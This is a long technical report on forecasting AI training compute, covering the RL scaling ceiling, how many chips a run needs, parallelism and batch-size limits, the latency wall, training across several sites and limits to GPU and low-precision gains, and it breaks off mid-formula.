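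For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. This is strong evidence that a stable recipe's results can be predicted over a doubling of compute, but weaker evidence about frontier runs. Even at the full speed of the GB200 chips they used, about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s each, 100,000 GPU-hours is less than 0.2% of the compute estimated for Grok 4. They also measured success mainly on problems like those used in training.

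*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers have. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. A developer who sees only that part can't tell how far away the ceiling is. Both formulas reliably predicted results in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but were less consistent for coding and planning.

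The ceiling depends on the model, dataset and recipe, so a developer can raise it by changing any of them. Khatri's experiments applied the same RL method to models of different sizes. A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using only a sixth as much RL compute.

### How much a model learns from each reward

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL yields very little learning per unit of compute. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, whereas in RL with a right-or-wrong reward, it may generate thousands of tokens and then receive at most one bit of information.

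In Khatri's set-up, an attempt could contain up to 14,336 tokens of reasoning and solution. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, pretraining text carries about 2.8 bits per token, or about 41,000 bits over the same number of tokens. Each RL token takes at least eight FLOP per parameter, compared with six for pretraining. By this count, a full-length attempt provides less than 1/50,000 as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

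Counting the information in each training signal exaggerates RL's disadvantage, because much of the information in ordinary text concerns the writer's choice of words or facts of little use, while the reward concerns exactly the ability the developer wants. RL can also reward solutions that no human has written down. Small amounts of RL have been very productive. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for RL on R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, as for pretraining. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as they would have with 10 times the pretraining compute, although these models also cost much more to run.

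RL is productive only when the model already succeeds some of the time. If half its attempts succeed, each reward provides one bit of information on average, compared with about 0.01 bits if one in a thousand succeeds. Millidge argues that RL began to work because language models had become good enough to earn rewards without a long search. Pretraining therefore made RL practical, and comparing the two as rival uses of compute leaves out part of their value.

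Ord's argument is more persuasive about the future. Raising RL from 3.75% of pretraining compute to 37.5% increases total training compute by only about a third, but another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by about 3.5. Developers have already used up much of the growth that adds little to the total. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Some of the apparent gain from RL also comes from longer answers. On difficult mathematics problems, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens generated, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the inference compute.

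### The faster rise since 2024

Progress seems to have sped up when developers turned to RL, though it should have slowed if RL were as unproductive as the count of bits suggests. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of frontier models over time. The best fit had a break in April 2024, with capability growing by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as fast. METR's research on the length of tasks that models can complete points to a similar acceleration in 2024.

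RL probably isn't the whole explanation, because the break comes several months before the first reasoning models. The break is also less certain than it appears from the figures. When Ho and colleagues ran the same procedure on artificial data with steady growth, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Their benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where RL has the clearest rewards. Still, every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so RL has at least helped to maintain rapid progress on these tests.

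GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, scored 0.56 units higher. With the average value of k, achieving that gain through training compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much. The comparison favors GPT-5 because it ran in its high-effort setting, which uses more compute for each answer.

### Whether better methods multiply compute or replace it

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes the best-known case for scale. Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use ever more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Khatri and colleagues apply the lesson to RL, where recipes that win at small budgets can lose at large ones. The transformer is another example, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts its benefit at 10–50× at large scale. On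 this reading, the most valuable inventions are those that turn more compute into more ability. Developers without much compute could not benefit fully from these inventions and would struggle to discover them, because their advantage is small in small experiments.

There is also good evidence that better methods can replace compute. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. It also observes that capabilities have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by inventions that depend on scale. However, these savings apply only to the final training run. Distillation requires a larger model that is already trained, and developing a new method takes experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

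Both readings fit the evidence because they apply to different situations. Better methods clearly replace compute for a developer that wants to match an existing model. A developer at the frontier still gains by training a larger model, even with better methods, so it has little reason to use less compute. The two readings imply different rates of progress if the largest training runs stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units of capability a year, roughly half the usual rate, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If many of those methods work only because compute keeps growing, the true figure would be nearer the bottom of that range.

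## Working out how many chips a run needs and how many can work together

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, but a developer at the frontier still has to fit its largest run onto real machines. Rearranging the hardware formula for training compute gives the length of the run in days:

days = C / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Take a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, on 200,000 H100s with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation:

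5×10^26 / (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 6.25×10^6 seconds ≈ 72 days

Doubling any one input doubles or halves the answer, so the inputs that matter most are the ones that could vary most.

| Input changed | Range | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 50% to 30% | 58 to 96 days |
| Peak speed | 8-bit to 16-bit numbers | 36 to 72 days |
| Number of chips | 400,000 to 100,000 | 36 to 145 days |
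| Training compute | a third to three times the estimate | 24 to 217 days |

The largest source of error for an outsider is the estimate of training compute. A developer knows its own training compute, so its main choices are how many chips to use and which numerical format. Utilisation matters less, provided it stays between 30% and 50% as the cluster grows.

The same formula gives the number of chips for a fixed schedule. Finishing in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 160,000 H100s for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, 6.4 million for 2×10^28, and 64 million for 2×10^29. Faster chips lower these counts, but the two larger runs would still need far more chips than anyone has yet used together.

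### Why chips run below their peak speed

The roofline model uses arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves to or from memory, to estimate how much of its peak speed the chip can reach:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph, speed rises with intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays flat. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, the line flattens at about 295 FLOP per byte.

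Multiplying two square matrices with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ FLOP. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, moving 3d² numbers, or 6d² bytes at two bytes per number. The intensity is therefore d/3 FLOP per byte, so when the matrices are small, the chip spends time waiting for data.

| d | Arithmetic time at peak | Memory time | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
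| 300 | 0.055 microseconds | 0.16 microseconds | 34% |
| 3,000 | 55 microseconds | 16 microseconds | 100% |

The two times are equal when d is about 890. This limits how finely a developer can divide the work. Suppose a developer splits the larger multiplication among 1,000 chips by cutting each of its three dimensions into ten. Each chip then has a multiplication of size 300 and runs at 34% of its peak, so the 1,000 chips together are only about 340 times as fast as one, not counting the time they spend exchanging results.

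Real chips fall short of the roofline too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports an average of 5.58×10^14 FLOP/s per GPU on 128 H100s, or 56% of the peak. It cites 7.95×10^14 FLOP/s, about 80% of the peak, as the most an H100 can achieve on matrix multiplication alone. Nearly half of the shortfall would therefore remain even if the chips only multiplied matrices, the operation that suits them best. The rest comes from other operations, memory traffic and communication.

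Reported utilisation is similar or somewhat lower for larger runs. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates it for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the figure for MegaScale, ByteDance's training system.

| Run | GPUs | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100s | 49% |
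| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| MegaScale, 175-billion-parameter model | 12,288 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, passages of 131,072 tokens | 16,384 H100s | 38% |

Utilization varies between these runs mostly for reasons other than the number of GPUs. The cleanest comparison is within Llama 3.1, where doubling the GPUs lowered utilization by two percentage points. Meta kept the batch the same size, so each copy of the model processed half as many tokens per batch.

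### Failures

Utilisation figures usually cover only the time a cluster is running, and large clusters often stop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, including 419 unexpected ones, or about one every three hours. Because all the GPUs work on the same step, one broken GPU can force the whole job to restart, and one slow GPU can slow down thousands of others. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If the 41% utilisation excludes the stoppages, the average over the whole period was at least 37%.

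Failures become more frequent as chips are added. At Llama 3.1's rate per GPU, a run on 200,000 H100s would stop unexpectedly every 15 minutes. Meta lost at most about 17 minutes per interruption on average, so a run of that size with the same recovery time would make almost no progress. Failure rates also vary widely. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, about six times Llama's rate per GPU.

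Developers have become much better at recovering from failures. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), failures wasted 56% of the time in training OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, on 992 A100s. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept training productive 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Some faults produce no error message, and ByteRobust finds them only after they have affected training, when the loss or the gradient suddenly jumps. Failures are a serious engineering problem that grows with the cluster, but developers have so far kept it under control.

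### Four ways to divide a run

Data parallelism splits the batch among copies of the model. Each copy computes a gradient from its share of the tokens, and the copies add their gradients together before the update. Each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter per step, however many copies there are. In Llama 3.1's 16,384-GPU set-up, a copy occupied 128 GPUs, so each GPU had to receive roughly 19 gigabytes. Its 400-gigabit link could carry this in 0.4 seconds, while the whole step took about 6 seconds. Doubling the number of copies with the same batch size would halve each GPU's arithmetic per step. But the exchange would take just as long, so with enough copies the exchange would take longer than the arithmetic.

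Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across chips. The chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications before they can continue, so this method demands the most from the network. Developers usually confine it to one server, where Nvidia's fast NVLink connections join eight GPUs. Over larger groups, quadrupling the number of chips cuts each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but its traffic only to a half, so communication eventually takes longer than the arithmetic.

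Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers. The chips only need to pass each token's intermediate results from one stage to the next, which takes little bandwidth, but later stages sit idle until the first results arrive. To shorten the wait, developers cut the batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the p stages. The idle share of the time is

(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

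With 16 stages, chips are idle 48% of the time with 16 microbatches and 19% with 64. Better schedules reduce the idle time further. One computes weight gradients while chips would otherwise be idle, and can remove the idle time entirely if there are at least 2p − 1 microbatches, where p is the number of stages. But splitting a batch into more microbatches makes each multiplication smaller, which lowers the arithmetic intensity. A model also can't have more stages than layers.

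Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models and places different experts on different chips. In every layer, each token's intermediate results have to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts. The number of experts limits how many chips a developer can spread them across. Each expert receives only part of the batch, so its multiplications are smaller. If the tokens are unevenly distributed among the experts, some chips have to wait for others.

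Developers combine the methods because the number of chips is the product of all the degrees of splitting, while the traffic from each method grows with its own degree. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, which takes 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. It kept the tensor groups inside servers and spread the data-parallel copies across the slower parts of the network.

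### The critical batch size

A larger batch lets more chips work on the same step, and it also gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient. Once the estimate is accurate, extra tokens hardly improve the update. A widely used approximation by McCandlish and colleagues (2018) gives the reduction in loss from one step with a batch of B tokens as

ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + B_crit/B)

where ΔL_max is the reduction from an infinitely large batch and B_crit is the critical batch size. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss is then proportional to 1 + B_crit/B, and the number of tokens to 1 + B/B_crit.

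| Batch size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Tokens, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11× | 1.1× |
| Critical | 2× | 2× |
| Ten times critical | 1.1× | 11× |

Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps and adds almost no compute while the batch is far below the critical size, but once it is far above that size, doubling it nearly doubles the compute and saves very little time.

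The critical batch size grows as the model improves, because when fewer errors are left to correct, it takes more examples to determine how to adjust the weights. Meta raised Llama 3.1's batch from 4 million tokens to 8 million early in training and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical size directly at different points in training and found a similar pattern for models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with a small batch at first and enlarged it as the critical size rose, reaching a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

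*Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size, B_crit, grows as a power law in the number of training tokens, D. It also cites a fit by Zhang and colleagues, based on a model with 302 million parameters, in which B_crit is 22.91 × D^0.47. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the same law with a constant of 17.75. For Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens, the two versions give critical batch sizes of 36 million and 28 million tokens, compared with the 16 million that Meta used.

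A small experiment in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also suggests that batches can be larger than this law implies. Models trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with every batch size tested. The differences were within 0.001 for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens and within 0.004 for 2 million. Under Zhang's law, the critical size for this much data is about 1 million tokens, although researchers define the threshold in different ways. The results could differ at frontier scale, since a run the size of Grok 4 would use about 4,000 times as much data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says the cost of experiments explains the shortage of research on a related quantity, the batch size that gives the best final model.

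### The latency wall

Gradient descent steps must run one after another, because each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Within a step, the layers must also be computed in order. More chips can shorten the time spent on arithmetic, but they can't remove the fixed delay in starting a multiplication and sending its result.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate the largest run that these delays allow. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, Nvidia's previous leading chip. Adding the network delay, they assume 9 microseconds per multiplication. Epoch AI works through an example with 120 layers:

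- Each layer has two multiplications that must follow each other in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds.
- Three months is long enough for about 1.8 billion such steps.
- With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 7×10^15 tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for nearly 400 trillion parameters, and 6ND gives roughly 2×10^31 FLOP.

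This limit is called the latency wall, and adding chips doesn't raise it. Past runs were far below it. Llama 3.1's training steps took more than 1,000 times the minimum time, and reaching the wall would take 40,000 times the compute of the Grok 4 run. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the wall between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

### Where adding chips becomes inefficient

Chips start to spend too much time waiting for data well before a run reaches the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the limit at the run size where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models trained on H100s over three months, they put it at about 2×10^28 FLOP.

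The limit exists because the number of chips has to grow faster than the work they can share in each training step. Under Chinchilla's rule, a run with four times the compute trains a model with twice as many parameters on twice as many tokens. Finishing in the same time takes four times as many chips. If the batch size and the number of layers don't change, each step contains only twice as much arithmetic, so each chip does half as much per step. Eventually each chip's share is so small that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

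Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simple formula also shows what moves the limit:

largest efficient run ∝ (batch size × training time / number of layers)²

Doubling the batch or the training time therefore allows a run four times as large. The baseline assumes a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months of training. With Llama 3.1's batch of 16 million tokens and 126 layers, the limit rises about tenfold, to 2×10^29 FLOP. Extending the run to 8.6 months, beyond which longer training is no longer worthwhile, would raise the limit about another eightfold. These adjustments assume that the batch size and the number of layers keep growing at about the same rate in larger models. That is plausible but poorly tested, because researchers have published little on how deep a model should be.

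Faster connections help too. The next table gives the limits for dense models under other assumptions. The limits come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, except the one for Zhang's law, which comes from Epoch AI.

| Change from the H100 baseline | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| None | 2×10^28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1×10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4×10^29 FLOP |
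| Both | 5×10^31 FLOP |
| Batch size grows by Zhang's law | 3×10^30 FLOP |
| Batch size grows by DeepSeek's law | 3×10^33 FLOP |

Cutting delays or raising bandwidth alone gives a modest gain, but doing both gives a very large one, because each removes only one of the two bottlenecks. Newer GPU racks partly achieve this by connecting more chips at NVLink speed. Under DeepSeek's law, from a 2024 paper on its open models, the batch can grow as C^0.33, an exponent twice the baseline's. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were overtrained.

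The baseline ignores failures and assumes that the work divides evenly between experts. Overtraining also lowers the limits, since a smaller model trained on more tokens takes more steps and has smaller matrices to divide. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that the simple estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. Even so, with the batch sizes developers already use, a limit of 2×10^28 FLOP looks too low. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030 is probably achievable without a large loss of efficiency if training takes longer or connections improve.

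### Training across several sites

A run of that size may need more electricity than one site can supply. The most direct solution is to keep training in the ordinary way and build very fast links between sites. This doesn't affect the quality of the model, because every step is the same as it would be at a single site. A Chinchilla-optimal run of 2×10^28 FLOP over 90 days, with 16 million tokens per batch, would train a model of about 13 trillion parameters and take about half a second per step. If each site has to receive two 16-bit numbers per parameter in that time, it needs a link of about 0.9 petabits (0.9×10^15 bits) a second. Epoch AI expects 4 to 20 petabits a second between data centres to be feasible by 2030 on existing trends, enough for runs of 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP. It also thinks Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre.

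DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the traffic by synchronising less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps, then the sites average their parameter changes. A second optimiser applies that average to a shared model, usually with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. Every site then continues training from the updated model. With H = 30, the link in the example above would need to carry about 30 terabits a second instead of 900.

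The drawback is that the copies drift apart between synchronisations. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens. The table gives the difference in loss.

| Parameters | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
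| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. For the largest model in the table, eight copies raised the loss by 0.025. Ordinary training would need about 25% more compute to make up that difference, judging by how quickly loss fell between the 1.3-billion and 2.4-billion-parameter models. The difference with four copies would take about 6% more compute. Charles and colleagues then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo beat data-parallel training, as their scaling laws predicted, and used less than a hundredth of the communication. It also worked with larger batches.

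But the comparison makes training at separate sites look better than it is. DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, beats ordinary training at every model size, so part of the advantage comes from the second optimiser. Training the 2.4-billion-parameter model with two copies instead of one raised the loss by about 0.3%. The study's training times are calculated for idealised networks. The 10-billion-parameter run used about 10^22 FLOP, some 40,000 times less than the estimate for Grok 4.

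Later versions address the remaining communication. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lets the sites exchange data while they continue training, and *DiLoCoX* (2025) is designed for training models with over 100 billion parameters on slow links. They are most useful to groups that must combine scattered clusters over ordinary connections. A frontier developer that can afford several giant data centres can probably also afford the fibre between them, and would then have little reason to accept even a small loss in quality.

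## Projecting the improvement of GPUs

A 90-day training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would take 64 million chips at the H100's speed, so a forecast for 2030 depends heavily on how much chips improve. The chips used in frontier runs have become about 41% faster each year since 2018. Whether that can continue depends on where the gains came from and how much more each source can provide.

### How a GPU works

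A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction as well as to do the arithmetic. In a CPU, nearly all the energy goes to this overhead. An instruction that performs a 16-bit addition uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the addition itself uses 0.03. A GPU spreads the overhead by sending one instruction to a group of 32 threads, which apply it to different data. When one group waits for memory, the processor switches to another.

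Fetching data also uses energy. In *Scaling of Machine Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2018) reports that multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules on an older manufacturing process. Reading one such number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a larger memory on the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. GPUs therefore keep as much data as they can near the arithmetic circuits. The V100, released in 2017, had 5,120 cores, 20 megabytes of registers, 16 megabytes of cache and 16 gigabytes of HBM.

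The V100 also introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in one operation. The 64 multiply-adds in that operation share the overhead of a single instruction.

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic energy | Overhead | Total per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 31.5 pJ |
| Four-part dot product | 4 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 9 pJ |
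| Tensor-core matrix product | 64 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 2.2 pJ |

The V100 reached 1.2×10^14 FLOP/s on its tensor cores, compared with 1.5×10^13 on its ordinary cores with 32-bit numbers. Of this eightfold difference, a factor of two comes from using 16-bit numbers and a factor of four from the tensor cores themselves.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's fastest inference chip performed 3.94×10^12 operations a second in 2012 and 4×10^15 in 2023. *IEEE Spectrum* named this rise "Huang's Law" after Nvidia's chief executive, according to Merritt's Nvidia blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) divides the gain among four sources.

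| Source | Gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16× | 40% |
| Complex instructions, such as tensor cores | 12.5× | 37% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

Cutting the number of bits to a quarter gave a gain of 16 because the size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules.

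Only part of the thousandfold gain applies to training. The H100 reaches 4×10^15 operations a second only with 8-bit numbers and sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed if two of every four weights are zero. Developers usually find out which weights they can set to zero only after training, so training seldom benefits. Without sparsity and with 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, a gain of about 250-fold. Training in 8 bits raises the gain to 500-fold.

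Complex instructions offer little further improvement. In 2018, overhead already accounted for only 30 of the 140 picojoules used by a tensor-core instruction, so removing all of it would save about a fifth of the energy. Sparsity could provide a one-time doubling of training speed if developers learned to train with it. Other gains would have to come from number formats and the manufacturing process.

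### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. Fewer exponent bits narrow the range of numbers a format can hold, and fewer mantissa bits leave wider gaps between them. In low-precision training, the program stores the main copy of the weights in 32 bits so that tiny updates aren't rounded away. Before each matrix multiplication, it rounds the inputs to a shorter format, and the chip adds up the products in a longer one.

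Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes 8-bit training as widely adopted and tests a 4-bit format, NVFP4. Its four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. To cover a wider range, NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor and the whole matrix a 32-bit one. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the block's scale is 0.03/6, or 0.005. Dividing by this scale turns 0.012 into 2.4, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

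If every small gradient rounded to zero, the matching weights would never change. Nvidia therefore rounds gradients at random, with odds that make the average correct. The 0.2 becomes 0.5 in 40% of cases and zero otherwise. An outlier forces a large scale on its whole block, so Nvidia also mixes the numbers with a Hadamard transform before rounding. This turns a single 16 among fifteen zeros into sixteen numbers of size 4. Applying the same transform to both matrices leaves their product unchanged. Nvidia used 16 bits for 16% of the layers it would otherwise have rounded, mostly at the end of the network, because training failed when all of them used 4 bits.

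Keeping those layers in 16 bits reduces the speed-up. In Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. Four-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 and six times as fast on the later GB300. If 16% of the arithmetic stays in 16 bits and the rest uses 4 bits, a GB200 takes 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of the 16-bit time, compared with 0.5 for training entirely in 8 bits. This makes it 1.35× as fast as 8-bit training, or 1.7× on a GB300. Moving the sensitive layers to 8 bits, which Nvidia also suggests, would raise these figures to 1.7× and 2.3×. The attention comparisons also stay in 16 bits, so real gains will be smaller.

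### What 4-bit training does to the model

In *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025), models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, ended close to the loss of 16-bit training. Newer tests of similar length include *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) and *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which also puts the optimiser and attention in 4 bits. The longest direct comparisons come from Nvidia's 2025 paper and from Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*

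| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.59% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87–2.88%, depending on the method |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
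| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | slightly above 1.5%, compared with 8-bit training |

The short runs are weak evidence. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training broke down only after 300 billion tokens.

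One of Nvidia's tests helps convert these gaps into extra compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens ended with a loss 1.5% above the 16-bit loss using NVFP4 and 2.5% above it using MXFP4, a coarser 4-bit format. Training with MXFP4 took 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.2% requires about 45% more training, which is more than a GB200 gains by moving from 8 bits to 4, while closing a gap of 0.81% requires about 28% more, which roughly cancels the gain.

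The exchange rate could be much worse at frontier scale. In the refit of Chinchilla's law, ten times the compute of the Grok 4 run lowers the total loss by only 0.9%, so a permanent gap of 1% would outweigh it. Test scores suggest less damage. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 62.62% after 8-bit training, and did slightly better in mathematics overall. It scored lower in coding, 56.7% compared with 59.5%, but Nvidia suspects that difference is noise.

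Larger runs also show smaller gaps between 4-bit and 16-bit training. Nvidia trained its open model *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in 4 bits. After 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, it branched off a copy and trained that copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The average difference between the branches and the main run was below 0.4%, and for the last branch it had fallen to 0.03% by the end. But each branch started from a model trained in 4 bits, so the comparison cannot reveal any lasting harm from that earlier training. Switching to 16 bits near the end of a run also narrows the gap.

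These results show that 4-bit pretraining is practical, but its net gain over 8-bit training is uncertain. Multiplying chip speed by two or three to account for the switch is probably too optimistic. A factor between 1 and 1.7 fits the evidence better.

### A possible floor for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models at different precisions and found that using fewer bits has much the same effect on the loss as removing parameters:

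N_eff = N (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. The cube appears because the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and the attention calculation each contribute one factor. Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to N × D × P, so the best precision maximizes the number of effective parameters per bit. They estimate that this is 7–8 bits, regardless of the compute budget. With these formulas the optimum is 1.9γ, so γ is about 3.9.

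| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Effective parameters per unit of compute (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.85 |

Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the lost precision. If the developer fixes the model's size and trains it on more data, the best precision rises, so very short formats are less suitable for heavily overtrained models.

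The law overestimates how much modern 4-bit training raises the loss. Combined with the refit of Chinchilla's constants, it predicts a loss about 5% above the 16-bit result for 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, while Agrusa and colleagues measured less than 1.2%. Kumar's fits used integers instead of floating-point numbers, rounded only the forward pass and made no exceptions for sensitive layers. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) also reports large errors when it applies this law to floating-point training at low precision. Its own law sets a different limit, an amount of data beyond which further low-precision training makes the model worse. That amount is larger for larger models and for formats with smaller blocks.

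In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) used their own scaling law to conclude that training in 4 bits can compete with training in 8 or 16. Nobody has shown the same for 2 or 3 bits in a large run. Chip designers are more likely to make better use of 4 bits than to use fewer. Dally, for example, proposes storing logarithms, which would limit the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number to 9%, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format and 33% for an integer. That would improve accuracy more than speed. Designers have therefore nearly exhausted the gains from moving from 32 bits to 4, and they cannot repeat them.

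### Smaller transistors and the limit on energy

Until the mid-2000s, Dennard scaling accompanied Moore's law, and each new generation of transistors was faster and more efficient as well as smaller. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor k. The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by k³. In the same area, k² times as many transistors fit, each can switch k times as fast, and the total power stays the same. With k = 1.4, a chip of the same area gets twice the transistors and 1.4 times the clock speed without running hotter.

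Smaller transistors once let designers fit more of them in the same area without increasing the chip's power. This ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without letting current leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. Packing in more transistors now produces more heat unless designers save energy in other ways. The V100 and the H100 have nearly the same area, but the H100 has 80 billion transistors instead of 21 billion. Its 16-bit speed is about eight times as high, and it draws 700 watts instead of 300. So efficiency improved 3.5-fold in about five years, and higher power provided the remaining factor of 2.3.

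Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far efficiency can rise in CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

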